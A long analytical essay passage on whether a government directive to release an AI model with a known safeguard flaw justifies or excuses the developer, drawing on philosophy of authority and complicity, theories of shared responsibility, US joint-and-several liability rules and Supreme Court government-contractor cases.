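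The June order is a harder case. The Commerce Department had a partner's report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. If the report was credible, restricting access for a few weeks was probably within the range of error, even if officials had misread the danger. Anthropic complied and publicly disputed the order, much as Estlund would want a subordinate to do. But the government did not publish the order, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the department made a competent effort to get the answer right. Estlund considers open, adversarial debate important to the authority of a decision to go to war, and by the same reasoning, secret orders have a weaker claim to obedience.

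Renzo thinks that an order from a legitimate state acting in good faith creates only a presumption in favour of obeying. The presumption no longer holds when the subordinate is justified in believing that the state has made a mistake and is sufficiently confident of it. He also requires subordinates to check more when a mistake is more likely or would be more serious. An AI firm whose safety team has advised delay already has a reason to check.

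Renzo is particularly concerned with victims who are not subject to the authority. A wrongly convicted prisoner may have some duty to accept the rulings of his own country's courts, even mistaken ones. But if a state orders its citizens to dispose of toxic waste in a way that harms people in another country, those people have no such duty to that state. An attacker who exploits the released model could easily target foreign companies, and the agency had no more right to impose that loss on them than the firm did.

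Estlund objects that Renzo's conditions give no independent weight to how bad the harm would be. Under those conditions, a subordinate who suspected that obeying would help destroy civilisation, but wasn't sure enough of it, would still have to obey. Renzo answers that refusing could be equally disastrous if the order was needed to prevent the collapse. Both errors are possible with AI, since releasing a system can arm an attacker and delaying it can leave a hospital without a defence.

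### Wolff and McMahan against transfer

Robert Paul Wolff argues in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that no one can have the authority these arguments need. He says people have a primary duty to be autonomous, which means deciding for themselves what is right and taking responsibility for it. An autonomous person may do what an official tells her, but not because the official told her. Someone who stops deliberating and simply obeys is still responsible for what she does. A firm could therefore treat the agency's intelligence about attackers as evidence, but it would need to be able to defend the release without citing the agency's order.

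Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, argues that even if Raz's theory is correct, it only reduces the conflict between authority and autonomy, because one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. Gur also quotes the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who thought that people who submit to authority lose their sense of responsibility, but a person can lose that sense and still be responsible.

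Wolff's argument also creates a problem for people who want AI companies to be careful. If no directive can bind a firm that disagrees with it, a firm that thinks a safety regulation is misguided need not follow that regulation unless the firm has some other reason to.

Jeff McMahan argues more narrowly that a government's order to its soldiers cannot remove other people's right not to be killed. People who defend themselves against an unjust attack have done nothing to lose that right. A soldier on the unjust side may have an excuse, such as ignorance or a threat, but he still acts wrongly. McMahan's argument applies to the release case if the attacker's victims had a right that the firm not expose them to this danger.

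McMahan rejects the comparison with punishment. He thinks some acts, such as executing someone you know to be innocent, are too objectionable for any institution to make permissible. Estlund replies that anyone who agrees must either say that the jailer should ignore the verdict too or explain why only death makes the difference. One possible reason is that a court can release a prisoner if it discovers its mistake. Estlund sets that possibility aside, but it matters for AI. A firm can switch off a model that runs on its own servers when someone finds an attack, but it cannot take back the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, once it has published them.

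Estlund does not claim to have refuted McMahan's side, and in 2025 he called his own position neither obvious nor absurd. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) criticises both Estlund and Renzo for failing to distinguish seriously wrong orders that bind from those that do not. In *Legitimate Authority, Following Orders, and Wars of Questionable Justice* (2010), Lefkowitz argues that Estlund's theory also allows soldiers to judge for themselves whether their wars are just.

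Someone judging an AI firm can often avoid choosing between them, because many directives fail Estlund's conditions. The choice matters when an agency did meet those conditions, and it seems reasonable to demand more of the agency's procedure when the harm would be severe or irreversible. Estlund also expects more of generals than of lower-ranking soldiers, who have a harder time finding out whether anyone has properly considered if a war is just, and are less likely to have an acceptable alternative to obeying. The chief executive who spoke to the agency is more like a general, and the engineer who switched on access is more like a lower-ranking soldier.

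### When a threat excuses the firm

Estlund doubts that a command alone can excuse the person who obeys it, because a command does not by itself make refusal difficult. An excuse has to come from something else, such as blameless ignorance or a heavy penalty for refusing.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt showed why a threat alone does not excuse the person threatened. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), he imagines that a man called Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat drives him to act, it may excuse him. If he acts only for his original reasons, he is responsible, even if the penalty was so severe that he could not have refused. Frankfurt concludes that inability to do otherwise excuses a person only if he acted solely because of it. A firm that had already decided to release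 the model therefore cannot use a later threat as an excuse.

In a later essay, *Coercion and Moral Responsibility* (1973), Frankfurt argues that a threat counts as coercion only if the victim cannot resist the desire to avoid the penalty. It isn't enough that giving in was the sensible choice. That test suits a terrified person better than a board comparing forecasts. For a firm, it makes more sense to ask whether anyone could fairly expect it to accept the penalty, which depends on what complying would do to other people.

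Suppose the safety team had estimated a 20 percent chance that an attacker would find the flaw during the eight weeks and cause the full $100 million of damage. The expected loss to other people would be $20 million. If refusing the agency would cost the firm a $5 million contract, the firm should still refuse, because complying would impose an expected loss four times as large on people who had no say. Bankruptcy would be a much better excuse, but it would still not make the release right, since a company may not ordinarily endanger strangers to save itself. If the likely harm were deaths instead of money, few commercial losses would be large enough to excuse the release.

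The firm's alternatives also matter. Anthropic used several of them in 2026:

- **Going to court.** Anthropic's lawsuits over the two designations each took months to decide, so litigation alone might not help a firm that must act by Friday.
- **Giving up the contract.** Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier. Estlund accepts that a jailer may resign with due notice, but doubts that he may resign on the spot to avoid carrying out a sentence. A company that has promised nothing beyond a commercial contract should have more freedom to leave.
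- **Going public.** This can cost a great deal too, if the California court is right about why the government punished Anthropic.

Anthropic refused although it stood to lose billions of dollars. This shows that a large developer could refuse, but it would be unfair to expect the same of a start-up whose only customer is the government. When a threat excuses the firm, the blame passes to the official who made the threat only if that official knew or should have known about the flaw.

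### Warning the agency before obeying

When the firm understands the danger better than the agency does, as it often will, it has a duty to warn the agency. If it keeps quiet, the agency has not considered all the evidence the firm has, so the firm loses the justification that Estlund's argument might have given it. The agency may even be blameless, in which case the blame stays with the firm for keeping quiet.

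A warning from the firm gives the agency a chance to correct its mistake. If officials investigate and give a reasonable answer, the firm has a better case for deferring to them. If they ignore the warning, they are more to blame, but the firm also has less justification for obeying, because it now knows that nobody in government has considered the danger. It would then have to refuse or argue that it complied under threat.

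For the same reason, the warning has to be specific. "We have some concerns about timing" would leave the agency knowing little more than if the firm had said nothing. The firm should describe the flaw, say how an attacker could use it and explain what the eight weeks would achieve.

Estlund considers a jailer who saw someone other than the prisoner commit the crime. He leaves open whether the jailer must still hold the prisoner, but allows that there might be a narrow exception to the duty to obey. He sees no clear way for a soldier to be as certain about whether a war is just. Engineers may have reproduced the attack themselves and watched the safeguard fail. If so, they seem closer to the jailer than to the soldier, and may have a claim to the same exception. Their forecast that an attacker will find the flaw within eight weeks is less certain than what they saw.

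Sometimes the agency knows more than the firm. In the hypothetical case, an official might know that criminals are already probing for the flaw and hide this from the firm, withholding the fact most likely to change its decision. An engineer or chief executive who could not have discovered this is less to blame for complying, although a chief executive who read the safety team's warning still bears some blame.

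### Grading the firm's complicity

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), analyse how much blame people deserve for contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. They consider how bad the main wrong is, how voluntarily and knowingly the person contributed, how much the contribution mattered, and how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The table applies these factors to four versions of the release case. The firm's contribution is essential in all of them, because the agency had no model to release.

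| What happened | How free was the firm to refuse? | Did the agency know about the flaw? | Did the firm want the release? | Firm's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official telephoned, and the firm complied without mentioning the flaw | Free | No | No | High |
| The agency threatened the firm's survival, and the firm warned it before complying | Barely | Yes | No | Low |
| The agency tested the flaw, answered the warning reasonably and issued a binding order | Only by breaking the law | Yes | No | Little or none |
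| The chief executive hid the flaw and asked the agency for an order | Free | No | Yes | Very high |

These grades are judgements, and someone who agrees with McMahan would give the firm more blame in the third version. The analysis also treats the agency as the main wrongdoer, which is doubtful in the first and fourth versions. The agency didn't know about the flaw in those versions, so the firm looks like the main wrongdoer.

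### Whether an order excuses a firm that wanted it

The fourth version involves an *invited directive*, an instruction that the recipient sought, or welcomed as cover for what it wanted to do. A chief executive tired of arguing with her safety team might ask a friendly official to order the release, then tell the board she has no choice.

She cannot claim coercion, because on Frankfurt's account she did not act only because of the order. Hobbes's distinction does not help her much either, because she originated the instruction, and the agency is its author only in name. If she concealed the team's advice, the agency's mistake was also her doing. The official is partly to blame if a competent person in that job would have asked what the safety team thought.

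A firm that wanted an order can still be justified in obeying it. A jailer who dislikes a prisoner does nothing wrong by locking him up after a fair trial. Similarly, a firm eager to release its model may receive a carefully considered order that a reluctant firm would also have had to follow. Its eagerness makes it harder to believe that it contested the order properly, but the order can still justify the release if the agency had all the relevant facts and made up its own mind.

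A firm may also ask for a decision in good faith. It could send the agency the safety team's full report and ask whether the hospitals' need for the model outweighs the risk. This is sensible because the agency understands that question better. But the firm should not ask officials to decide whether its safeguard works if its engineers can judge that better.

We can test the firm's good faith by asking what it would have done if the agency had told it to wait. If the chief executive would have ignored that instruction or looked for a more agreeable official, she was not deferring to the agency's judgement when she followed the order to release.

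## Whether a second responsible party makes the firm's share smaller

If the order neither justified the release nor excused the firm, the firm may admit blame but argue that its share should be smaller because the agency is also to blame. This claim of dilution works only if one party's guilt can reduce another's.

### The pie picture of responsibility

The argument treats responsibility for the $100 million loss as a pie, so a bigger slice for the agency leaves less for the firm. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected this picture in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985). He accepted that several people can be responsible for one outcome, but denied that any of them is less responsible simply because the others are too. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls the picture the "pie fallacy" and has developed the case against it.

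Kaiserman compares two killings. In one, an assassin shoots a victim dead. In the other, he fires the same shot, but a second assassin's bullet hits the victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed. The first assassin does the same thing for the same reasons in both cases, and his bullet is just as deadly. But if responsibility were a pie, he would have all of it in the first case and only part in the second.

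On Kaiserman's view, how responsible someone is for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the connection between them: how much the person's action contributed, how freely they acted in response to reasons, and whether they could have foreseen what would happen. Someone else can change these facts. If B secretly gives A a drug that makes him violent, A is not responsible for the injuries he causes, because he had no control. He would be no more responsible if he had swallowed the drug by accident and nobody was to blame, because he would have had no control then either. Likewise, the agency's guilt does not by itself reduce the firm's responsibility, but the agency can reduce it by hiding a fact from the firm or leaving it with worse options.

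Derek Parfit criticised a related way of counting, the "share-of-the-total" view, in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984). This view gives each participant a fixed fraction of whatever the group achieves. The magazine Philosophy Now retells one of his examples, in which four people can save a hundred lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people by herself. The view credits her with only 25 lives for joining the others, so going elsewhere looks better. But if she leaves, the hundred die and only the fifty are saved.

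A firm can make the same mistake about harm. Suppose it knows that releasing the model now would bring hospitals $50 million in benefits but also lead to the $100 million loss. If it counts itself as one of three contributors, along with the agency and the attacker, it might put its share of the loss at $33 million and decide the release is worthwhile. But nobody else has the model, so holding it back would prevent the whole loss.

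Considering only the difference one party makes can also lead to the wrong answer. If two assassins shoot the same victim and either bullet would have killed him, neither assassin made a difference to whether he died. Parfit therefore also held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If two developers released models with the same flaw, and either model was enough for the attack, neither could escape blame by pointing to the other.

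### Whether a smaller contribution means less blame

The best defence of dilution relies on degrees of causal contribution. Kaiserman's assassin cases come from the philosopher Sara Bernstein. In a third case, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit him. Kaiserman agrees that the first assassin is less responsible here, since his shot was only part of what caused the death. A firm could similarly say that its release was only part of the cause of the loss. *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) uses the name "dilution principle" for the view that a group member's responsibility is proportional to their causal contribution, and describes the view as natural.

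But the first assassin's responsibility does not depend on the second's guilt. He would be no more responsible if the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself. He may also be just as much to blame as if he had acted alone, because he intended to kill and presumably thought one bullet would do it. Zimmerman would not accept that the first assassin is less responsible at all. Any shot kills only if other conditions hold, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest, and Zimmerman saw no reason to treat another person's action differently. Kaiserman replies that when we assign responsibility, we count the second shot as a cause and the missing vest as background.

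Measuring contributions is also difficult. Bernstein argues that no leading theory of causation captures the differences in contribution that seem to matter for moral responsibility. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a formula in 2004:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

A person's responsibility score is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that person did. If a committee approves a release by five votes to four, each "yes" vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each of the five scores 1. If the vote is nine to nothing, four other members would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so N is 4 and each voter scores 1/5.

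In the release case, the formula gives both the firm and the agency a score of 1, provided the loss would not have happened without the release and the firm would not have released the model without the instruction. The firm's score would fall to 1/2 if a rival had given the attacker an equally good opportunity. Kaiserman thinks the formula commits the pie fallacy. It gives a lower score to the assassin whose bullet was enough to kill than to the one whose bullet would not have killed on its own, and he thinks the order should be reversed.

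The release case also differs from the shootings because the agency, the firm and the attacker acted one after another. Kaiserman considers a man who plants a bomb and lights a fuse that fizzles out. A passer-by who also hates the victim relights it. The man who planted the bomb seems less responsible than if the fuse had worked the first time, though his responsibility would not seem reduced if lightning had relit it. Kaiserman thinks our judgements about such cases depend on whether the later event was normal or proper in the circumstances.

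A developer builds safeguards because it expects people to attack its models, so it can hardly treat an attack as a freak event like the lightning. Similarly, if the firm had no reasonable alternative to obeying the agency, its obedience was normal, and we can treat the agency's instruction as sufficient for the release. That makes the agency more responsible for the loss, but whether it makes the firm less responsible depends on the firm's own position.

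### The problem of many hands

Dividing responsibility like a pie is especially tempting when dozens of people have worked on a decision. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, a 1980 paper by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, examines how the problem of many hands affects governments.

In the release case, an analyst might have described the flaw too mildly, and a manager might have cut the warning to one line in a summary. The chief executive relied on the summary, and a junior official passed on a deadline that someone else had set. Each person's contribution can look too small, or too constrained by their job, to deserve blame.

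Thompson thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole, distorts the idea of responsibility. He instead asks whether each person's action or omission was a cause of the outcome, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he argues that the usual excuses are weaker than they sound. He also cites Bovens among the scholars whose work supports holding individuals responsible inside organisations.

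People often excuse a harmful act by saying that someone else would have done it anyway. If this excuses one person, it also excuses every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. So an engineer who knowingly switched on a dangerous model can't excuse herself by saying that a colleague was ready to do it.

When officials say they had no choice, Thompson thinks they usually mean that they did not choose their options. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a decision, and we can judge it against the alternatives he had. Thompson's example is American regulators who may have had to allow risky deep-water drilling but could have insisted that oil companies spend more on safety. A chief executive who had to release the model might still have been able to warn the customers or tell the agency about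 the flaw.

Ignorance is a poor excuse for executives who should have known that a certain kind of mistake was likely, even if they could not have predicted the particular one. Thompson's example is a drilling team with strong incentives to finish quickly. A directive with a short deadline creates similar pressure, so the chief executive should expect that people may leave things out of summaries.

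It also helps to describe the failure precisely. If investigators ask who caused the $100 million loss, they may find too many people to blame any of them. Asking who could have told the agency about the flaw before the release may narrow the list to three people.

Members of inquiries are sometimes reluctant to name people. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. The commission's report stated that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, which made it harder to work out which jobs needed to change. The commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill also did not apportion blame, but it traced the blowout to a series of identifiable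 mistakes.

Thompson admits that even after an inquiry has blamed everyone it fairly can, the harm may be much larger than their mistakes seem to account for. He would then ask who designed the organisation badly or failed to fix it, and would appoint particular people to watch for such defects.

Kaiserman suggests a similar way of tracing responsibility back to earlier decisions. We blame drunk drivers for crashes they could not control, because they chose to drink. After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, a judge threw out the manslaughter cases against senior employees. The company's poor communications had helped their defence, because prosecutors could not prove that they knew about earlier sailings with the doors open. Under Kaiserman's approach, investigators would ask who had allowed communications to get so bad. At an AI developer, they could ask who decided that safety warnings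 should reach the chief executive as one line in a summary.

### How courts divide the loss

Several people can each be fully to blame for a loss, but a court cannot make each of them pay the victims the full $100 million, so it needs a rule for deciding who pays. In *Partial Liability* (2017), Kaiserman argues that a defendant should owe compensation only to the extent that their wrongdoing contributed to the harm. American states have adopted different rules.

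Suppose a jury finds the firm 30 percent at fault, the government 60 percent and the attacker 10 percent. The victims did nothing wrong. The government is immune from their lawsuit, the attacker has no money, and the firm can pay but has no legal defence.

| Rule | Firm pays | Victims recover | Victims' remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $100 million | $100 million | None |
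| Each pays its own share, and the jury counts the government's fault | $30 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| Each pays its own share, and the jury leaves out the government's fault | $75 million | $75 million | $25 million |

The $75 million comes from comparing the firm's fault only with the attacker's. Their combined fault is 40 percent, and the firm's 30 percent is three quarters of that. The attacker owes the other $25 million, which the victims cannot collect.

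Kionka (1994) explains in *Recent Developments in the Law of Joint and Several Liability* that the main purpose of joint and several liability is to make defendants bear the risk that one of them cannot pay. A defendant who pays more than its share can normally seek *contribution*, or repayment from the others, but immunity can block this. Under Oregon's *Right of contribution among joint tortfeasors*, for example, a defendant has no right to contribution from anyone who is not liable to the victim. If the government were immune, a firm that had paid the government's share could not get the money back.

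Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own share, so the victim bears the risk that one of them won't pay. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws* (2018) notes that the phrase acquired this meaning only after states began to limit defendants' liability.

Supporters of the change argued that joint and several liability had become unfair once courts began letting victims who were partly at fault recover damages. They thought such victims should share the risk that a defendant cannot pay. This argument is weak when applied to the victims in the release case, who did nothing wrong.

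### Which states follow which rule

In 1994 Kionka counted fourteen states with pure joint and several liability, including Maryland, Massachusetts and Virginia. Twelve had pure several liability, and the other twenty-four mixed the two. Some states have changed their rules since, so a court or an inquiry needs the current statute.

California divides only some kinds of damages by fault. According to White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability* (2020), these include damages for humiliation and injury to reputation. Defendants remain jointly and severally liable for economic losses, so the firm could owe the full $100 million in California if the victims' losses were purely financial.

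Utah limits each defendant's liability to its own share of fault under the Utah Code's *Comparative negligence* section, and usually counts the government's fault if it is large. Under *Separate special verdicts on total damages and proportion of fault* (2008), juries assign fault to immune parties as well as defendants. If the immune parties' combined fault is 40 percent or more, the court leaves that share with them, so the firm in the example would pay $30 million. If it is less, the court redistributes it among the others.

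A single percentage point can therefore be expensive in Utah. If the jury put the government at 40 percent, the firm at 50 and the attacker at 10, the firm would owe $50 million. If it put the government at 39 percent and the firm at 51, with the attacker still at 10, the firm would owe about $84 million. The Utah Code forbids anyone to tell the jury about this effect.

Oregon also has several liability, but *ORS 31.600* forbids juries to compare a defendant's fault with that of someone who is immune. This rule produces the $75 million figure, but the firm could easily owe more. The section also excludes anyone outside the court's jurisdiction, which may include a foreign attacker. Notes to *Contributory negligence not bar to recovery* also cite an Oregon decision that intentional misconduct does not count as "fault" for this purpose. If the attacker is also excluded, the firm has all the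 remaining fault and owes $100 million. It could still use the agency's conduct to argue that its own release was not a substantial factor in causing the loss.

Other states use thresholds, according to *Joint and Several Liability*, a list compiled by the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit lawsuits. In South Dakota, a party with less than half the fault is jointly liable for at most twice its share, so a firm with 30 percent of the fault would owe at most $60 million. In South Carolina, joint and several liability generally does not apply to a defendant with half the fault or less. The firm would owe $30 million there if the jury included the government when dividing fault. If the jury left the government out, the firm's share would rise to 75 percent and it could owe the full damages.

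### What the jury's percentages measure

These rules can change the firm's bill by $70 million without changing anything the firm did. The jury's percentages also measure each party's fault relative to the others'. If jurors scored each party's wrongdoing separately and gave the government 6 points, the firm 3 and the attacker 1, the firm would have 30 percent of the total. If the government had done nothing wrong, the firm's same 3 points would be 75 percent of the total. A court can therefore reduce what the firm pays without deciding that the firm was less to blame.

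Large damages do not prove serious wrongdoing. The Florida Senate recounted in 2008 that Disney once had to pay 86 percent of a plaintiff's damages, although it was only 1 percent at fault, because Florida then applied joint and several liability. The state changed its law in 2006, but litigants kept arguing about whether jurors should consider the fault of people who were not parties to the case.

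Finding the government 60 percent at fault does not make it liable. The Utah Code bars using that percentage to hold an immune party liable in any lawsuit. ALEC's *Joint and Several Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, uses percentages for absent parties only to work out the fault of those present.

The agency may not be in court to defend itself. Under a rule like Utah's, the firm would have reason to exaggerate the agency's fault, and the victims would have to defend the agency. While the government's share stayed above the threshold, each percentage point of fault the victims moved from the agency to the firm would be worth another $1 million to them. An inquiry that later relies on the verdict should check whether anyone from the agency gave evidence.

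## When following government instructions is a defence in court

The firm in the last examples had to pay because it had no legal defence, but a firm that acted on a valid government instruction may have one. If the defence succeeds, the firm owes the victims nothing, so nobody needs to work out its percentage of the fault. The US Supreme Court has shaped this defence in cases about naval officers and government contractors, two of which it decided in 2026.

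### Orders that exceed the government's power

*Little v. Barreme* (1804) arose from an undeclared naval war with France. Congress had authorised the navy to stop American ships sailing to French ports, but the Secretary of the Navy, acting for President John Adams, ordered captains to stop ships sailing from those ports as well. Captain George Little obeyed and seized a ship that had just left one, which he suspected was American but was actually Danish. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), Little had acted "with pure intention" but still had to pay the owner damages because the orders went beyond the power Congress had given the president.

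Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had first thought the orders might excuse Little from paying damages, even though they could not make the seizure lawful. The rule he finally adopted puts the risk of an invalid order on the person who obeys it. This seems harsh on a captain at sea, who could hardly ask a court whether the Secretary had read the statute correctly.

Little may not have borne the cost himself. Justice Samuel Alito noted in *Hencely* that people could not sue the federal government for such wrongs at the time, so they sued the officer, and Congress often passed a bill to reimburse him. It appears to have done so for Little, in which case the federal government bore the cost, but only because Congress chose to pay.

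A company that obeys an invalid order today cannot count on Congress to do the same. Suppose a military contractor had broken a contract with Anthropic because of the ban Hegseth announced on 27 February, which he had no power to impose. The ban would be a poor defence if Anthropic sued.

### Orders that the government had the power to give

A firm that received a valid order would rely on *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The federal government had hired a construction company to redirect the Missouri River to make it easier to navigate. The company built dikes where the contract specified and, as expected, the river washed away almost 100 acres of the Yearsley family's farm. The family won at trial but lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court agreed that the company was not liable.

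Justice Elena Kagan explained in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026), reproduced by FindLaw, that a contractor acting as the government's agent is liable for harm only if it exceeded its authority or the government had not validly given it that authority. In *Yearsley*, the government had a legal right to flood the land and passed that right to the company by contract, and the company did only what the contract required. The law therefore treats the company as having done nothing unlawful, which makes the defence more like a justification than an excuse.

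### Equipment built to the government's design

In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a similar defence protects companies that sell equipment to the government. A Marine helicopter had crashed off Virginia during a training exercise, and its pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer under state law, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required a hatch that opened outward, so the manufacturer could not have met both the contract and the duty the father claimed.

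The Court held that federal law can displace, or *preempt*, state law when the two conflict in this way. Nobody can sue the federal government over its choice of a helicopter design, because Congress has kept the government's immunity for discretionary decisions. If people could sue the manufacturer for following the same design, companies would have a reason to depart from what the government had chosen. Under *Boyle*, the supplier has a defence if it meets three conditions:

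1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The conditions about specifications help to show that the government chose the dangerous feature. The warning condition exists because a supplier could otherwise hide a danger to avoid the risk of losing the contract, without becoming liable for the harm. Officials who approve a hatch after a warning may have decided that its benefits are worth the risk, but if nobody told them about the risk, they have made no such decision for the courts to respect.

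The condition covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so it gives AI developers no reason to look for flaws. A developer that tests its models carefully will have more to disclose than one that hardly tests them.

*Boyle* also gives an example in which the defence would normally fail. The government orders an air conditioner and specifies how much cooling it must provide, but not how to build it. If state law requires a certain safety feature, the manufacturer can include the feature and still give the government what it ordered. Manufacturers also generally have no defence when the government buys a stock model, since it did not choose the design.

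### Why the defence does not prevent a trial

GEO Group runs a detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, for U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Alejandro Menocal, whom GEO held there in 2014, sued on behalf of the centre's detainees over two policies. One required them to clean the common areas without pay or face penalties of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. The other offered $1 a day for work such as cooking and laundry. Menocal claimed that the cleaning policy broke a federal ban on forced labour and that the $1 wage unjustly enriched GEO under Colorado law.

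GEO argued that ICE's contract had authorised and directed both policies. The district court disagreed in October 2022. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the court found that ICE had not directed or required GEO to compel labour or limit pay to $1 a day. It found that GEO had developed the policies itself, so the case had to go to trial.

GEO appealed immediately. Federal courts usually allow an appeal only after the whole case is over, but they make an exception for immunity from suit, because a right not to stand trial can't be protected once the trial has happened. The Supreme Court therefore had to decide whether *Yearsley* gives contractors immunity from suit or a merits defence.

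On 25 February 2026 all nine justices agreed that the *Yearsley* protection is not an immunity. An immunity can protect a defendant who acted unlawfully, whereas *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if it acted lawfully. Kagan wrote that the protection "runs out" when a contractor acts under an illegal authorisation or exceeds a legal one. GEO also argued that it shared the government's own immunity, but Kagan answered that this immunity does not pass to those who act for the government. The federal government supported Menocal on the question.

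Alito agreed with the result but thought Kagan's distinction was too simple, because officials can claim *qualified immunity* before a trial even though it often depends on whether they broke the law. He asked instead whether making contractors wait to appeal would endanger an important public interest, and concluded that it would not.

A judge can still accept a *Yearsley* defence before trial. But if the judge rejects it, an AI developer may have to hand over documents and send its executives to testify before it can appeal. The developer still has to answer for the release, even if it turns out not to be liable. This also benefits the victims, who may learn from the trial what the agency knew.

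### The bombing at Bagram Airfield

In *Hencely*, the government played a much larger part in the harm. Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, worked at Bagram Airfield, the largest American base in Afghanistan. On Veterans Day 2016 he put on a suicide vest and walked towards a five-kilometre race on the base. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, and Nayeb detonated the vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries and is permanently disabled. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a far greater tragedy.

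The military had helped put Nayeb on the base. Its "Afghan First" policy required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, to support the local economy and the Afghan government. Military staff interviewed and screened Nayeb, learned that he had been involved with the Taliban, and approved him anyway. A subcontractor of Fluor, which provided logistics at Bagram, then hired him to work in a vehicle yard.

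The military had also told Fluor how to supervise workers like Nayeb. He had a red badge, and the base's rules required Fluor to escort red-badge holders everywhere except at their work sites and to keep them in constant view. When his shifts ended, Fluor relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee instead of escorting him to the exit. On the day of the attack, nobody noticed for nearly an hour that he was missing.

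Army investigators found that Fluor's supervisors poorly understood who was responsible for watching Nayeb. He had slept on the job and left his work area without a reason, and Fluor could have fired him for either. He had also checked out tools he did not need for his work and used them to build the bomb on the base. The investigators called Fluor's complacency and lack of reasonable supervision "the primary contributing factor" in the attack. The Army had an interest in this conclusion, since the obvious alternative was to blame its own screening. However, Fluor did not dispute that military officials had found it in breach of its contract.

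Hencely could not sue the government, which is immune from claims arising from combat. He sued Fluor under South Carolina law for negligence in supervising Nayeb, keeping him employed and letting him have the tools. Two lower courts ruled for Fluor. One of them, the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, held that in wartime federal law blocks such claims against a contractor that takes part in combat activities under military command, even if the contractor disobeyed the military.

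The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this rule on 22 April 2026 by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government told it to do "the very thing" that the lawsuit is about. The military had required Fluor to hire Afghans. On Hencely's account, it had not required Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised, let him walk around the base alone or give him tools he could use to build a bomb. Fluor could have obeyed both the military and South Carolina's negligence law, just as the manufacturer in *Boyle*'s example could have added a safety feature to the air conditioner.

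Fluor and the government also argued that the Constitution blocks lawsuits against contractors in a combat zone, because it gives the power to wage war to Congress and the president. Thomas replied that American courts had heard claims about wartime conduct since *Little*. In 2008, the Defense Department had itself told contractors not to expect the government's sovereignty to protect them from responsibility for their own actions.

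Like the Fourth Circuit, the Court assumed that Fluor had acted against its instructions. It sent the case back without deciding whether Fluor had been negligent. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) notes that the decision also overrides similar rules in the D.C. and Third Circuits, and that Congress could still protect contractors by statute.

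### The military's own part in the attack

The majority treated the military's decisions and Fluor's conduct separately. The military decided to let Nayeb, a former member of the Taliban, work at Bagram, but Fluor was responsible for escorting him, and the military's mistake did not give Fluor a defence for its own. If Hencely had claimed only that nobody should have hired Nayeb, he would have come much closer to challenging the government's decision and might have lost.

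Alito, who dissented with Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, doubted that a trial could keep the two apart. Fluor planned to blame the military, which would not be a party to the case. Fluor might demand sensitive documents about security at the base and question commanders under oath, and a jury might have to decide whether the military should have let Nayeb in. Alito thought that the Constitution keeps state law out of such questions. He also worried that contractors in a war zone would start weighing a commander's orders against what a jury might decide years later.

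The majority pointed out that, according to the Fourth Circuit, Hencely's claims did not require a court to judge whether military decisions were reasonable. This is a good answer about Hencely's claims, but a less convincing one about Fluor's defence, where Alito expected those decisions to come up.

Alito also thought Fluor might have to pay for the military's mistakes. If Fluor and the military were jointly and severally liable under South Carolina law, Fluor could owe all of Hencely's compensatory damages, because the military is immune. South Carolina's fault threshold might not protect Fluor if the jury had to leave the military out when it divided the fault. Fluor could still try to prove that the military alone was responsible, or cite the military's role to argue against *punitive damages*, which courts award to punish a defendant. The choice of law is also uncertain, and Alito thought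 the trial court might have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016.

### Testing an order to release a model

Someone assessing an AI developer's defence can draw four questions from these cases:

1. Did the government tell the developer to do the very thing that the victims complain about?
2. Did the government have the legal power to give that instruction?
3. Did the developer stay within the instruction?
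4. Did the developer warn the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not?

The condition about warnings comes from *Boyle* and does not appear in Kagan's account of *Yearsley*. But a developer that kept quiet about a flaw may still struggle to rely on *Yearsley*, because the victims can base their claim on its silence. In the release case, the agency's instruction to release the model did not include hiding the flaw.

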